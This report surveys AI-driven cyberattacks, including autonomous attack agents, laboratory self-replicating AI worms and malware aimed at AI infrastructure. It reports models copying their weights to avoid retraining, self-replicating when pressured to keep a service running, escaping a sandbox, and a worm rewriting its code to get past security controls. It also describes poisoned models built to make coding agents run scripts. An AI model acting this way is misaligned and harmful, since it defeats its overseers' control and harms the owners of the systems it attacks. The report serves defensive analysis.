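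Attackers have long studied patches this way, because a patch narrows the search from a whole program to the few parts that changed. GTIG thinks attackers may therefore find it more efficient to use models on already patched flaws than to look for zero-days.

It is less clear how much of the attack ran without a person. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes an attack that AI ran from end to end, but its quotations from Google's report cover only vulnerability discovery and exploitation. A person had still built the system and supplied the keys for its models. The victims' data suggested a particular interest in French media, entertainment and education websites.

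Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked, according to *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026). The server held data stolen from victims, so its operator had broken in somewhere. But it also held ordinary scripts for guessing passwords, and the operator may have used those to steal some or all of the data.

*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) explains that, according to Google's report, attackers still rely on stolen login details and unpatched systems but now work faster and on a larger scale. John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, told Matthews much the same. The agents left a lot of traffic and other traces, which made them easier to detect, but GTIG expects them to become stealthier as the tools and models improve.

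AI has shortened the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation. In late August 2026, attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut's print-management software before a fix existed. Within a day of the flaws becoming public, security researchers had used language models to build working exploits. Four days after the disclosure, attackers began a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations, and the monitoring company GreyNoise believes that language models also wrote the exploits used in it. Riley reports that in one victim's network, the attackers took over the administrator account for the whole network within minutes.

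The other case went less well for attackers. On 21 October, developers patched two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but according to Otto, most did not work and were probably AI-generated. Defenders still lost time on them, because someone has to test an exploit to find out that it doesn't work.

Google also counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, up from about 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The increase is consistent with AI making flaws easier to find, but it is weak evidence that AI is the cause, because it is based on a single month and the count does not separate exploits made with AI from others.

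### Agents that anyone can download

Attackers can use an existing harness instead of building their own. Security professionals use penetration-testing tools to find a system's weaknesses by attacking it with its owner's permission, and several of these tools now run on AI agents. GTIG found one called CAIRN in an intrusion against the American aerospace sector. Another attacker used a customised version of PentAGI to scan organisations in Asia.

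The best documented example is ARTEX, an autonomous penetration testing framework that its developer published in July 2026. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and its AI agents turn the goal into commands and run them. Attackers were using it by August, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). In some intrusions, they gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting the victim. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people.

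The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October after reports of abuse, but others had already copied it. By early November, researchers had counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet. The count does not show how many belonged to criminals, since legitimate testers also use the tool, and it excludes panels behind firewalls.

ARTEX works with models from many companies. DeepSeek's models were the most common on the attackers' installations that researchers analysed. They were capable and cheap, and they produced no visible objections when a user presented the attack as a penetration test, which is why attackers chose them. Attackers can also make their victims pay for the models. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that Amazon found groups linked to China using ARTEX to steal keys for AI services, then using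 those keys to run the search for more keys. If a provider cancels one stolen key, such a group still has others to use.

The scale of the best-known ARTEX case is uncertain. Attackers compromised a backup service run by ConnectWise, a maker of IT management software, and Microsoft attributed the attack to Chinese state-backed hackers. The FBI stated in its 13 November alert that the compromise gave access to more than 2,250 of the service's customers. Six days later, JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprinted text that mentions only attempted sign-ins to those customers. The second wording is safer to rely on, since an attempted sign-in may fail.

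On 5 December the FBI issued a wider warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. It describes ARTEX as one example of a broader shift to largely automated attacks, whose targets include governments and law enforcement. The agents typically exploit several minor configuration mistakes together to gain administrative control.

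The FBI also notes that attackers increasingly avoid malware. They take over the accounts and keys that programs use to communicate with each other, so their activity blends in with normal business. An agent with valid login details can copy a company's data without installing anything, and software that looks only for malicious files won't detect it.

### Small groups and state-sized campaigns

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) argues that AI has largely removed the advantage in labour and tools that states once had over individuals and small groups. The report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

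One group of Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them undergraduates, targeted about fifty organisations. They ran AI agents around the clock to look for flaws in security products and network equipment. One such project produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. A flaw reported by a model may turn out to be unusable, but the group's own laboratory tests confirmed several previously unknown flaws in one major security product. The group also built working exploits for several families of network equipment.

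Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it, used AI agents to steal more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 companies in about 34 hours. The agents did nearly all of the work. In another case, the criminals went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them automatically for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code.

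A lone activist attacked European political parties, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. Anthropic says the campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen AI keys.

The largest espionage case in the report concerns a Russian operation whose targets included more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware. If so, they changed and rebuilt it until the products no longer recognised it. The group already had a state's resources, so the case is weak evidence on whether AI can help small groups catch up. It matters more for antivirus software, because evading each new signature used to take attackers working time and now takes much less.

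These cases support the claim about speed and labour better than the claim about skill. Anthropic judges that a year earlier the same campaigns would have needed many skilled people, but it has no comparable group working without AI to check this against. Most of the ShinyHunters intrusions began with stolen login details, which require less skill than a new exploit. Even with AI, the criminal who searched the Android apps carelessly left a server address and several of their own passwords exposed.

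States may also keep advantages that the report does not measure, such as patience, secrecy and the ability to use what they steal. Still, a few people reached dozens of organisations, and such reach was once the part of a state's capacity that depended most on staff numbers.

### How far to trust the reports

Google sees how people misuse Gemini and the break-ins its Mandiant unit investigates for clients, while Anthropic sees how people misuse Claude. Neither company can watch an attacker who runs an open-weight model on private hardware, and both learn little about attackers who rent models from a competitor. The popularity of DeepSeek among ARTEX users suggests that this gap is large. Google found exploit_agent only because its operator left a server exposed.

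For these reasons the companies may underestimate the use of AI, but they also have reasons to exaggerate its importance. Google sells security services, and a frightening report is good advertising for them. Anthropic sells models, and accounts of what Claude did for criminals advertise what it can do. Anthropic states that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable it found, so they don't show what ordinary cybercrime looks like.

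Other organisations have confirmed some of this. The FBI based its December warning partly on its own investigations, and Amazon's decoys recorded an AI agent at work. The FBI's November alert provides less independent confirmation because it draws heavily on research by security companies.

None of these sources reports what share of all attacks used AI. Hultquist came closest in September when he told ITPro, in *‘We can assume that all threat actors are using AI’*, that every attacker probably uses it in some way. He presented this as an assumption, and it would count someone who asked a chatbot to translate an email. The law firm Mishcon, in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), correctly reports that 67.3% of the accounts in the study of 832 used AI to write malware. Every account in that sample was already using AI, so the figure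 doesn't measure how common this is among attackers in general.

The share of attacks that use AI would be hard to measure reliably because investigators usually see what an attacker did, not which tools helped. They infer AI use from the style of the code or from how quickly an attacker revises a failed attempt, but attackers can edit the code to change its style, and conventional scripts are also fast.

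In 2025 many security professionals thought such reports were exaggerated. They pointed out that the new malware was crude and did little that older malware could not do, that agents still depended on people, and that the companies behind the reports had something to sell. They were right about PROMPTFLUX, which could not even rewrite itself. Their point about commercial interest still holds, and their point about novelty largely does too, since Google itself says attackers mostly exploit the same weaknesses as before.

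The argument that agents depend on people has held up least well. People still choose the goals and set up the systems, but exploit_agent went from a patch to an attempted attack without anyone directing it, and ARTEX has made similar automation available to people who could not have built it. Patching quickly and guarding passwords well still stop many of these attacks. But owners may have much less time to patch than the 59 days they had before WannaCry. The campaign against PaperCut's customers came four days after the flaws became public.

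## Can an AI-driven worm spread on its own?

An AI-driven worm can spread on its own in a laboratory. In 2026, two research groups built programs that used a freely downloadable language model to break into one machine after another and start new copies of themselves, with no human direction after launch. The target machines had planted flaws and no active defences, so it is much less clear how far such a worm would spread on a real network.

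An AI-driven worm works out an attack for each machine and tries a different one if that fails. It might enter one machine through an old software flaw and the next through a factory-set password, so one patch would not stop it, as one stopped WannaCry. Some conventional worms, such as NotPetya, also had more than one way in, but their programmers chose the methods before release.

### The Toronto worm

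Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, published the most detailed test in June 2026. They withheld the model's name and much of the harness so that nobody could use the paper as instructions for building a worm. They used an open-weight model from 2025 without further training. It fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, a type common in data centres and research groups but not in home computers.

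The worm has to find other machines on the network and the services they run, break into one of them, and install and start a copy of itself there. The harness divides this work into phases and checks that the model has finished each one before it begins the next. If an attack keeps failing, the harness makes the model try a different idea. The model often made mistakes when installing the worm on an unfamiliar system, so the researchers gave it ready-made tools for the routine parts. This conventional software did much of the copying, and the model dealt with whatever went wrong.

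The test network consisted of 33 virtual machines (simulated computers that run on larger ones) set up to imitate a company's network. They included servers, workstations and small connected devices, running several versions of Linux and Windows. Each had at least one planted weakness. Some were published software flaws, including the one EternalBlue exploits. Others came from carelessness, such as default passwords.

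Guan and colleagues ran the worm 15 times for seven days each, starting from one machine. On average it identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, took full control of 23.1 machines and put a working copy of itself on 20.4. Those copies made further copies, reaching about five generations on average and seven at most.

Guan and colleagues write that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but the 23.1 machines it exploited are 70% of the network's 33. They got 73.8% by dividing 23.1 by the 31.3 vulnerabilities identified. Their figure of 61.8% for machines carrying a copy of the worm is a percentage of all 33.

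The worm identified the right weakness in 82% of its attempts but gained full control in only 44%. In two thirds of the failures, it chose a suitable attack but made an error in the code, such as a misplaced quotation mark. It got as far as it did because when one copy failed, another could attack the same machine later with a new line of reasoning. Four independent attempts, each with a 44% chance of success, would have a 90% chance of at least one success, though in practice some machines were much harder than others.

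### Stolen computing power

Most office computers and household devices cannot run a model of this size. The worm was designed to install the model only on infected machines with a suitable graphics processor. On a camera or an ordinary workstation, it installed only the harness, which sent requests to a model on one of the stronger machines. If that machine went offline, the harness sent its requests to another.

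Unlike PROMPTFLUX, a worm that runs its own model doesn't need an API key that a company could cancel. The attacker also pays nothing for each new infection, because the victims supply the hardware and electricity.

The 15 main runs only simulated this step, however. The researchers had 30 graphics processors for all their experiments, so every copy of the worm sent its queries to a shared pool, whatever hardware it had captured. They tested it separately on machines with real graphics processors attached, and the worm installed a working model and a new copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts.

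Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the shared pool may have made the worm look faster than it would be, because a real worm with a single captured processor might have to wait for answers. They argue that the pool did not inflate the number of machines the worm reached, since a real worm could fall back on model servers it had captured earlier. This holds only while those servers stay online. The scenario also assumes that the worm has already captured some servers outside the company before it arrives, so it starts in the middle of an outbreak.

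### Flaws newer than the model

To test whether the worm could exploit flaws that were not in its model's training data, the researchers added three machines with flaws disclosed in April and May 2026. The harness supplied public information about the flaws while the worm was running. The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

For two of the three flaws, the worm worked from a single document that included published exploit instructions, and it succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts. It was adapting other people's exploits, and Guan and colleagues state that it used no zero-days. Adapting known exploits may be enough, because most attacks use flaws that are already public. An AI-driven worm with access to new security notices could learn new ways to break in after its release, possibly before many owners had patched their systems.

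The AI-driven worm's main weakness is speed. It took about five days to reach half the network, or roughly three machines a day, while Slammer doubled its infections every 8.5 seconds. The AI-driven worm was slower because it needed hundreds of answers from its model for each target, whereas Slammer attacked by sending one small packet. Guan and colleagues expect faster hardware and more efficient models to shorten this time.

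The number of infections grew at a steady rate at first and then slowed, without the early exponential phase that the growth equation for scanning worms predicts. A network of 33 machines is too small to show whether a larger outbreak would accelerate.

### Models that copy a model

Before 2026, researchers had mostly tested the parts of self-replication separately. RepliBench, a set of tests from 2025, covered four of them: obtaining resources such as computing power, copying a model's weights from where they are stored, installing them on new hardware, and staying there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a success rate above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups of tests when allowed ten attempts at a task, but it never had to do all the steps in a row. In the same year, Pan and colleagues had the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B copy itself to another machine, and it succeeded 70% of the time. They had given it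 access to that machine, so it did not need to break in.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested breaking in and copying together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. In each run, an agent on one machine had to break into a second machine through a vulnerable website, find login details there and use them to take over. It then had to transfer a model's weights, the software that runs them and the harness to the second machine. The researchers counted a run as a success only if the new copy answered requests.

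| Model | Weights it copied | Runs without a refusal | Took over the target | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 36 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 37 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 36 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | its own | 47 | 30 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | its own | 31 | 25 | 4 (13%) |
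| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 48 | 28 | 16 (33%) |

The rise from 6% to 81% in nine months came from the models' improved ability to install complicated software on an unfamiliar machine, not from better hacking. System administrators would want the same ability from a model. Claude Opus 4 took over the target in all 36 runs but transferred the weights in only eight. Opus 4.6 transferred them every time it got in, and in most cases it also got the model running. OpenAI's models improved as well, from no successes in 47 runs for GPT-5 to 12 in 36 for GPT-5.4.

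Only the Qwen models copied themselves. Claude's and GPT's weights are on their developers' servers, where the agents in the test could not reach them, so the researchers had Claude and GPT copy the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. The 81% therefore measures how well Opus 4.6 can install another developer's model, and the copy would have only Qwen's abilities for the next attack.

All these rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. If refusals count as failures, the rate for Opus 4.6 falls to 72%, for Qwen3.6-27B to 27%, and for GPT-5.4 from 33% to 15%. The rate for the larger Qwen model, which refused in 77 of its 124 runs, falls from 19% to 7%. Excluding refusals makes sense when measuring the ability of open-weight models, since an attacker can train them to stop refusing, but less sense for Claude and GPT, whose developers control the only copies.

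Air and colleagues note that Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on one graphics processor, matches GPT-5.4's success rate of 33%. The models had only 48 and 36 runs, so their true rates could easily differ by ten percentage points or more. The comparison still supports the broader point that small models anyone can download are not far behind the large commercial ones on this task.

The researchers also tested whether a copy could make another copy. They rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first with a single instruction. It broke into the second machine, installed itself there and passed the instruction on. The new copy did the same to the third machine, and the copy on the third did the same to the fourth. Each of the three attacked machines had a different flaw, and the instruction contained no exploit code. The three hops took 2 hours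 and 41 minutes. The researchers then ended the experiment while the last copy was still running.

The researchers had set up each machine so that the same name always led to the next target, so the copies did not have to search for it. One completed chain is also weak evidence of how often chains succeed. If every hop worked a third of the time, as in the tests with a single target, only one chain in 27 would complete three hops without a retry. In separate tests of later hops with the larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19% on the first to 9% on the second and 6% on the third.

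### Television boxes and other household devices

Both of these worms need expensive graphics processors, which few machines reachable from the internet have. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026), Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman conclude that small models may be months away from spreading without such processors, across household devices such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes.

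*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes a first test of whether such hardware can run a useful model at all. The test used 15 Android television boxes, bought for about $55 each. No box had enough memory for the 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, so each ran a small piece of it. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens, or word fragments, a second.

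At that speed, a 500-token answer takes 21 minutes. If an attack on an unfamiliar device needed 200 such answers, it would take the 15 boxes three days, though they could presumably reuse the attack on every device of the same type. This rough calculation fits Zhou and Freeman's estimate that the number of infected devices would double every few days.

In another test, a model with 9 billion parameters had to get a language model running on nine types of hardware, and it succeeded on eight. This matters because household devices vary so much that someone writing a conventional worm has to prepare for each type in advance, while a model can work out the differences when it reaches a device.

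The test of actual spreading used eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. The worm started on one and had to find the others, copy itself to each and set up a working model there. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that only one open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed all the steps. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

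GLM-5.2 can complete the whole process, but the smaller models that fit on cheap devices cannot yet. Zhou and Freeman expect this gap to close because small models have been improving quickly. If that rate continues, small models will match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026. This extrapolation can easily be off by some months, but Palisade's results also point to improvement. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B made working copies in 13% of its runs, while an earlier model of the same size made none.

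Small models also did better when each copy left notes for later ones. Their success rate at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. A worm could get better at spreading this way without any change to its model.

The estimate of how such a worm would spread is modelled on Kimwolf, a botnet that infected more than two million devices at its peak, most of them off-brand Android television boxes. Zhou and Freeman call the estimate rough because it is based on one type of device and one botnet, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic warns of AI ‘worms’ spreading across smart gadgets* (2026). Growing from one device to two million takes 21 doublings, or about nine weeks if each doubling takes three days and nobody removes the worm. Mirai took less than a day to reach 64,500 devices.

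A slow worm on household devices could still be hard to get rid of. Few people would notice that a television box was busy, many cheap devices never receive patches, and the worm would have no central server to shut down.

### How realistic were the tests?

Critics have mostly objected that the targets were too easy. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared the environments in Palisade's study to "soft jelly" in remarks quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. He thinks the research is valuable but expects the results to look far less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring. Air and colleagues concede much of this. Each of their test websites had a single, simple flaw, and breaking in exposed login details for the whole machine, which real websites rarely do.

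Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, was harsher about Anthropic's study. He pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the models, the models had explicit instructions to spread, and the target devices required no password. Nolan reports that Kurtzer concluded the researchers had set the experiment up to succeed and still had not shown what they claimed in the study's title.

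His facts are right. Zhou and Freeman themselves describe the results as an upper bound because of the missing password, and write that they do not yet have a "full rogue replicator". But the fact that the AI was told to spread is a weak objection if the worry is a criminal who would give it the same instruction. Devices without effective password protection are also fairly common. Mirai built a botnet of hundreds of thousands of devices that still had their factory passwords.

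Guan and colleagues can better answer the criticism that their targets were too easy, because they chose their flaws from standard lists of weaknesses that attackers exploit in practice. But every machine had at least one flaw, which was artificial. On a real network, the worm would spend much of its time on machines it could not enter. If the growth equation for scanning worms also applies here, a worm that found a tenth as many weak machines would spread about ten times more slowly, and the Toronto worm was already slow.

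The lack of active defence is therefore the most serious limitation. No human team could have cleaned machines faster than Slammer infected them, but a team might well keep up with three infections a day if it noticed them. The Toronto network had no antivirus software, no active firewall and no endpoint detection (software that watches what programs do on a machine). Every machine could also reach every other, which made spreading easier than on a network divided into separate parts.

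The Toronto worm would have been easy to notice because it contacted its other copies through unusual channels, added its own login keys to machines and tried the same stolen passwords in many places. The researchers deliberately gave it no means of hiding. They warn that an attacker could use the same reasoning to hide the worm. This is plausible, since a Russian espionage group has already used AI agents to rebuild malware until security products stopped recognising it. But that group had skilled people and state backing. A small model that already makes errors in 56% of its attacks might also make errors when it tries to hide.

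Another objection is that the models are large. The files for the larger Qwen model total about 119 gigabytes, nearly 300 million times the size of the packet that carried Slammer. Moving that much data across a monitored company network would probably attract attention, according to experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. One of them, Watkins, added that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos cannot feasibly replicate itself at present because it needs too many resources.

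This objection is strong for the largest models. Nolan reports that some are thought to have more than five trillion parameters. Even at one byte per parameter, such a model would take up more than five terabytes, and few compromised machines could run it.

This argument is weaker for smaller models. The Toronto design sends the model only to machines with a graphics processor and sends a much smaller program to the rest. Air and colleagues found that some agents, without being prompted, downloaded the weights from a public website instead of copying them from the previous machine. Such a download looks normal at a company that works with AI. It would stand out at a law firm or a hospital, but those organizations are also less likely to have the hardware to run the model.

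Air and colleagues add that a copy takes only 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. But the ten-day figure comes from a 2024 report on intrusions in general, and many intruders try to avoid detection. An agent that moves 119 gigabytes and then keeps a graphics processor busy may be noticed sooner.

Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is finding enough machines that have a graphics processor, are reachable from the internet and have a flaw that current open-weight models can exploit. They did not test this search. There are enough household devices, but for now they could run only weaker models, and much more slowly.

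### Does a person have to launch it?

A person launched every worm in these experiments. In the scenario that Guan and colleagues tested, an attacker decides to spread the worm and starts the first copy, which then spreads without human intervention.

Air and colleagues distinguish two dangers. The first is that a criminal or a state deliberately releases an AI-driven worm. Criminals and states already release conventional worms, the models are free to download, and renting the hardware to run Qwen3.6-27B costs one or two dollars an hour. This could happen without any change in AI systems' goals or behavior, because it only requires someone willing to give the instruction.

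In the other case, an AI agent starts copying itself on its own initiative. One argument for taking this seriously is that developers increasingly train agents to complete long tasks, and an agent is more likely to finish such a task if nobody shuts it down and it controls more resources. Training that rewards success could therefore also reward behaviour that keeps the agent running, even if the agent has nothing like a survival instinct. But this is a prediction about what training will produce, and developers can also train against such behaviour.

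The evidence so far is mixed. According to Air and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that it had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, although models' measured ability to self-replicate had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. Other researchers have prompted models to attempt it under special conditions. Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given an opportunity to copy its weights elsewhere, it did so in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a comparison group. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, more than half of the models tried to replicate when they controlled a group of servers and were under pressure to keep a service running.

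These experiments show that a model can start copying itself without a direct order. The researchers designed the situations to bring out this behaviour, so the results do not show how often the necessary conditions arise in ordinary use.

Models under test have also reached systems they were not supposed to reach. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited real vulnerabilities to escape its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. It did not copy its weights, so Anthropic could still shut it down. Such an escape is a serious failure of containment, but it does not by itself start a worm. To spread without its developer's help, a commercial model would also have to steal its own weights and find hardware powerful enough to run them. An open-weight model would not need to steal its weights, because they are already public.

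Anthropic and OpenAI have relaxed their rules on autonomous replication. The 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy removed it from the list of abilities that trigger stricter safeguards, and OpenAI moved it to a category that no longer delays a model's release. Both decisions predate Anthropic's report on household devices. Such policies have little effect on attackers who release a worm deliberately, since they can use models from developers that have none.

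Once a worm is running, it matters less whether a person or an agent started it. Morris launched his by hand and lost control of it within hours. The Toronto worm had no instructions to improve itself, but several times it rewrote its own code after a failed attempt, sometimes to get around security controls on the machine. Guan and colleagues therefore could not rely on safeguards inside the virtual machines, or even on the worm's own records of what it had done. They contained it from the host computers running those virtual machines, which the worm could not reach.

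## How could malware get into the machines that build and run AI?

The machines that build and run AI are unusually valuable targets. An intruder could copy a model's weights, steal the keys to AI and cloud accounts, use the graphics processors, read what users have typed, or secretly change how a model behaves.

Attackers have stolen keys many times and taken over large groups of AI machines to mine cryptocurrency. They have also reached machines that held private models and users' requests, though investigators have not confirmed that they copied the models. In the known cases where attackers changed a model's behaviour, they uploaded altered copies of free models to a public website. Changing a model inside its developer's systems could affect far more people, but none of the investigations into these attacks found that anyone had done so.

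Most of the attacks began when a developer downloaded something, such as a model file, a software package or an add-on for an AI agent. Others began with a server that its owner had left open to the internet.

### Model files that contain code

People who use open-weight models usually download them from Hugging Face, a website with more than three million public model repositories. For years the usual file format was pickle, Python's built-in way of saving an object to disk. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, some of which can call functions, including ones that run commands on the machine. Opening the file carries out these instructions, so a malicious model can run an attacker's code before anyone uses the model. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) describes a model file that would delete the user's files when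 loaded.

*Beyond F1* (2026) notes that Python's documentation warns of this danger. PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, offers a restricted way of loading files. Newer formats go further. A safetensors file contains only the model's numbers and a description of how to arrange them. It has no way to call a function, so loading it doesn't run any code from the file.

*PickleBall* (2025) found that pickle models were still common on Hugging Face and that their monthly downloads were increasing. Developers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle file beside it. More than a year later, *DITTO* (2026) found that people were still using pickle.

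Hugging Face scans pickle files for malicious code, but scanners miss some of it. *PickleBall* built two malicious models that got past two leading scanners. *DITTO* introduced a scanner that caught every malicious file in its own test collection and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a million harmless files would produce 7,000 false alarms. The test also can't show how well the scanner would do against attackers who had studied it.

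A model file can carry malware even if its format runs no code on loading. In November 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models in GGUF, a format popular for running models on one's own computer. Each GGUF file includes a chat template, a small script that prepares every prompt before the model receives it. The attackers altered this template to change how the models answered without retraining them.

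ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes five malicious models. Two had a Windows trojan hidden in their files, where it could do nothing by itself. An update on 26 November made both models begin every reply with a command that would release the trojan if someone ran it. The other three were designed to make AI coding agents download and run a script.

The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November, but the headline's word "victims" is too strong. The two models with the trojan accounted for 1,946 of those downloads, and anyone who downloaded them before the 26 November update got the trojan without the instruction to start it. Hugging Face has since blocked all five models, Dobler (2026) reported in *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware*.

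A repository can also contain program files, because some models need extra code to load. If users allow their software to run this code, a safe format for the weights does not protect them. On 24 November 2026, an attacker's AI agent, built with the ARTEX framework, used this route to publish malware that stole login details and was disguised as a small language model. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), based on research by the security company JFrog, reports that fourteen seconds after the upload, the malware ran on the agent's own machine and posted the agent's keys on Hugging Face.

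Five hours later the same account, under a new name, uploaded a second malicious model, and the site showed no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

### Poisoned software packages

Programmers build software out of packages, ready-made code that other people publish in public registries. The main registry is npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, the language of most AI software. An attacker who takes over a popular package can deliver malware to everyone who installs its next version, much as NotPetya reached the customers of a Ukrainian accounting program.

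Shai-Hulud, which appeared on npm in September 2025, made such takeovers automatic. When a developer installed an infected package, the malware searched the machine for keys and posted what it found in a public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It then logged in to npm as the developer, added itself to their other packages and published new versions. Security researchers call Shai-Hulud a worm, although it travels inside other people's software, like a virus.

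Krebs on Security (2025) reported at least 187 infected npm packages on 16 September, some of them from the security company CrowdStrike. A week later, *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the American government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, put the count at more than 500. CISA told developers to replace all their keys and return to package versions from before the attack.

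A second wave in November 2025 used more than 350 developers' accounts. BeyondMachines reports estimates of its size ranging from 492 to 1,000 packages. Counts for a related worm, ChainDrop, differ even more. On 5 August 2026, *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reported more than 400 packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* cited the security company Aikido for a count of over 1,300. Such early counts are best read as rough.

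### The worm reaches AI companies

The May 2026 wave, known as Mini Shai-Hulud, infected machines at two AI developers. It spread mainly through TanStack, a family of packages for building websites. On 11 May, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, according to TanStack's figures in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm* reported that the campaign eventually affected more than 170 packages on npm and PyPI.

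Some of those packages belonged to the French company Mistral, whose customers use them to connect their software to its models. Mistral (2026) found that one developer's device was involved and that the attack had not affected its wider infrastructure. The infected npm versions did not work because they referred to a file that did not exist. The PyPI version, which was online for about three hours, stole login details from Linux machines.

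The worm also infected two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware copied a limited number of keys and similar secrets from internal code repositories. These repositories also contained the certificates that computers use to check that an app really comes from OpenAI. The company replaced the certificates, and Mac users had to update their apps. It found no evidence that the attackers had reached user data or production systems, taken intellectual property, or misused the certificates. This is OpenAI's own account, but an outside firm took part in the investigation.

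The TanStack attack also exposed a weakness in one of the main defences. Many developers used to publish packages with a key that stayed valid for months or years, so a thief could use it long after the theft. PyPI and npm now support short-lived keys, which a project's release system obtains automatically for each new version. The release can also carry a signed record of where it came from. At TanStack, the attackers stole a short-lived key while the release system was using it. They used it to publish malware "under a trusted identity", in the words of an advisory on GitLab, a code-hosting service, and the malware carried a valid signature. Short-lived keys still help against a thief who finds one later, but a signature can't show that a package is harmless if the attacker controlled the system that released it.

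Automatic scanning has failed too, even against known malware. In September 2026, Aikido found an already documented version of Shai-Hulud in four new npm releases that had passed the registry's malware checks (Woollacott, 2026, *Is Shai-Hulud back?*).

Some companies use the same packages they publish for customers, so after an attack they can reinfect a rebuilt system by installing their own software. Sygnia, a security company that has worked on such cases, advises rebuilding the whole release process from trusted sources instead of only deleting the infected package, according to IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026).

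A variant that spread through the Tensorlake package on 8 October 2026 looked for cloud keys and for the settings of Anthropic's Claude, according to Cross (2026) in *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm*. The usual first response to such a theft is to cancel the stolen keys, but if the owner cancelled the GitHub keys while the malware was still running, it deleted everything in the user's home folder. Victims therefore had to remove the malware first, which gave the thieves more time to use the keys.

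### How many people install a poisoned package?

News reports often measure these attacks by how popular the packages are. The packages in the May 2026 wave had been downloaded 518 million times in total, but many of those downloads were of harmless versions. PyPI published a much more useful number for a March 2026 attack on LiteLLM.

LiteLLM is a library that lets a program use models from many companies, so a machine that runs it may hold keys for several of them. Attackers reached LiteLLM by first compromising Trivy, a program that checks software for vulnerabilities, on 19 March, according to Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). That exposed a key for publishing LiteLLM, and on 24 March the attackers released two versions that stole login details.

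People and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before the registry blocked them, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). The number of affected machines is probably lower, since automated systems often install the same package repeatedly.

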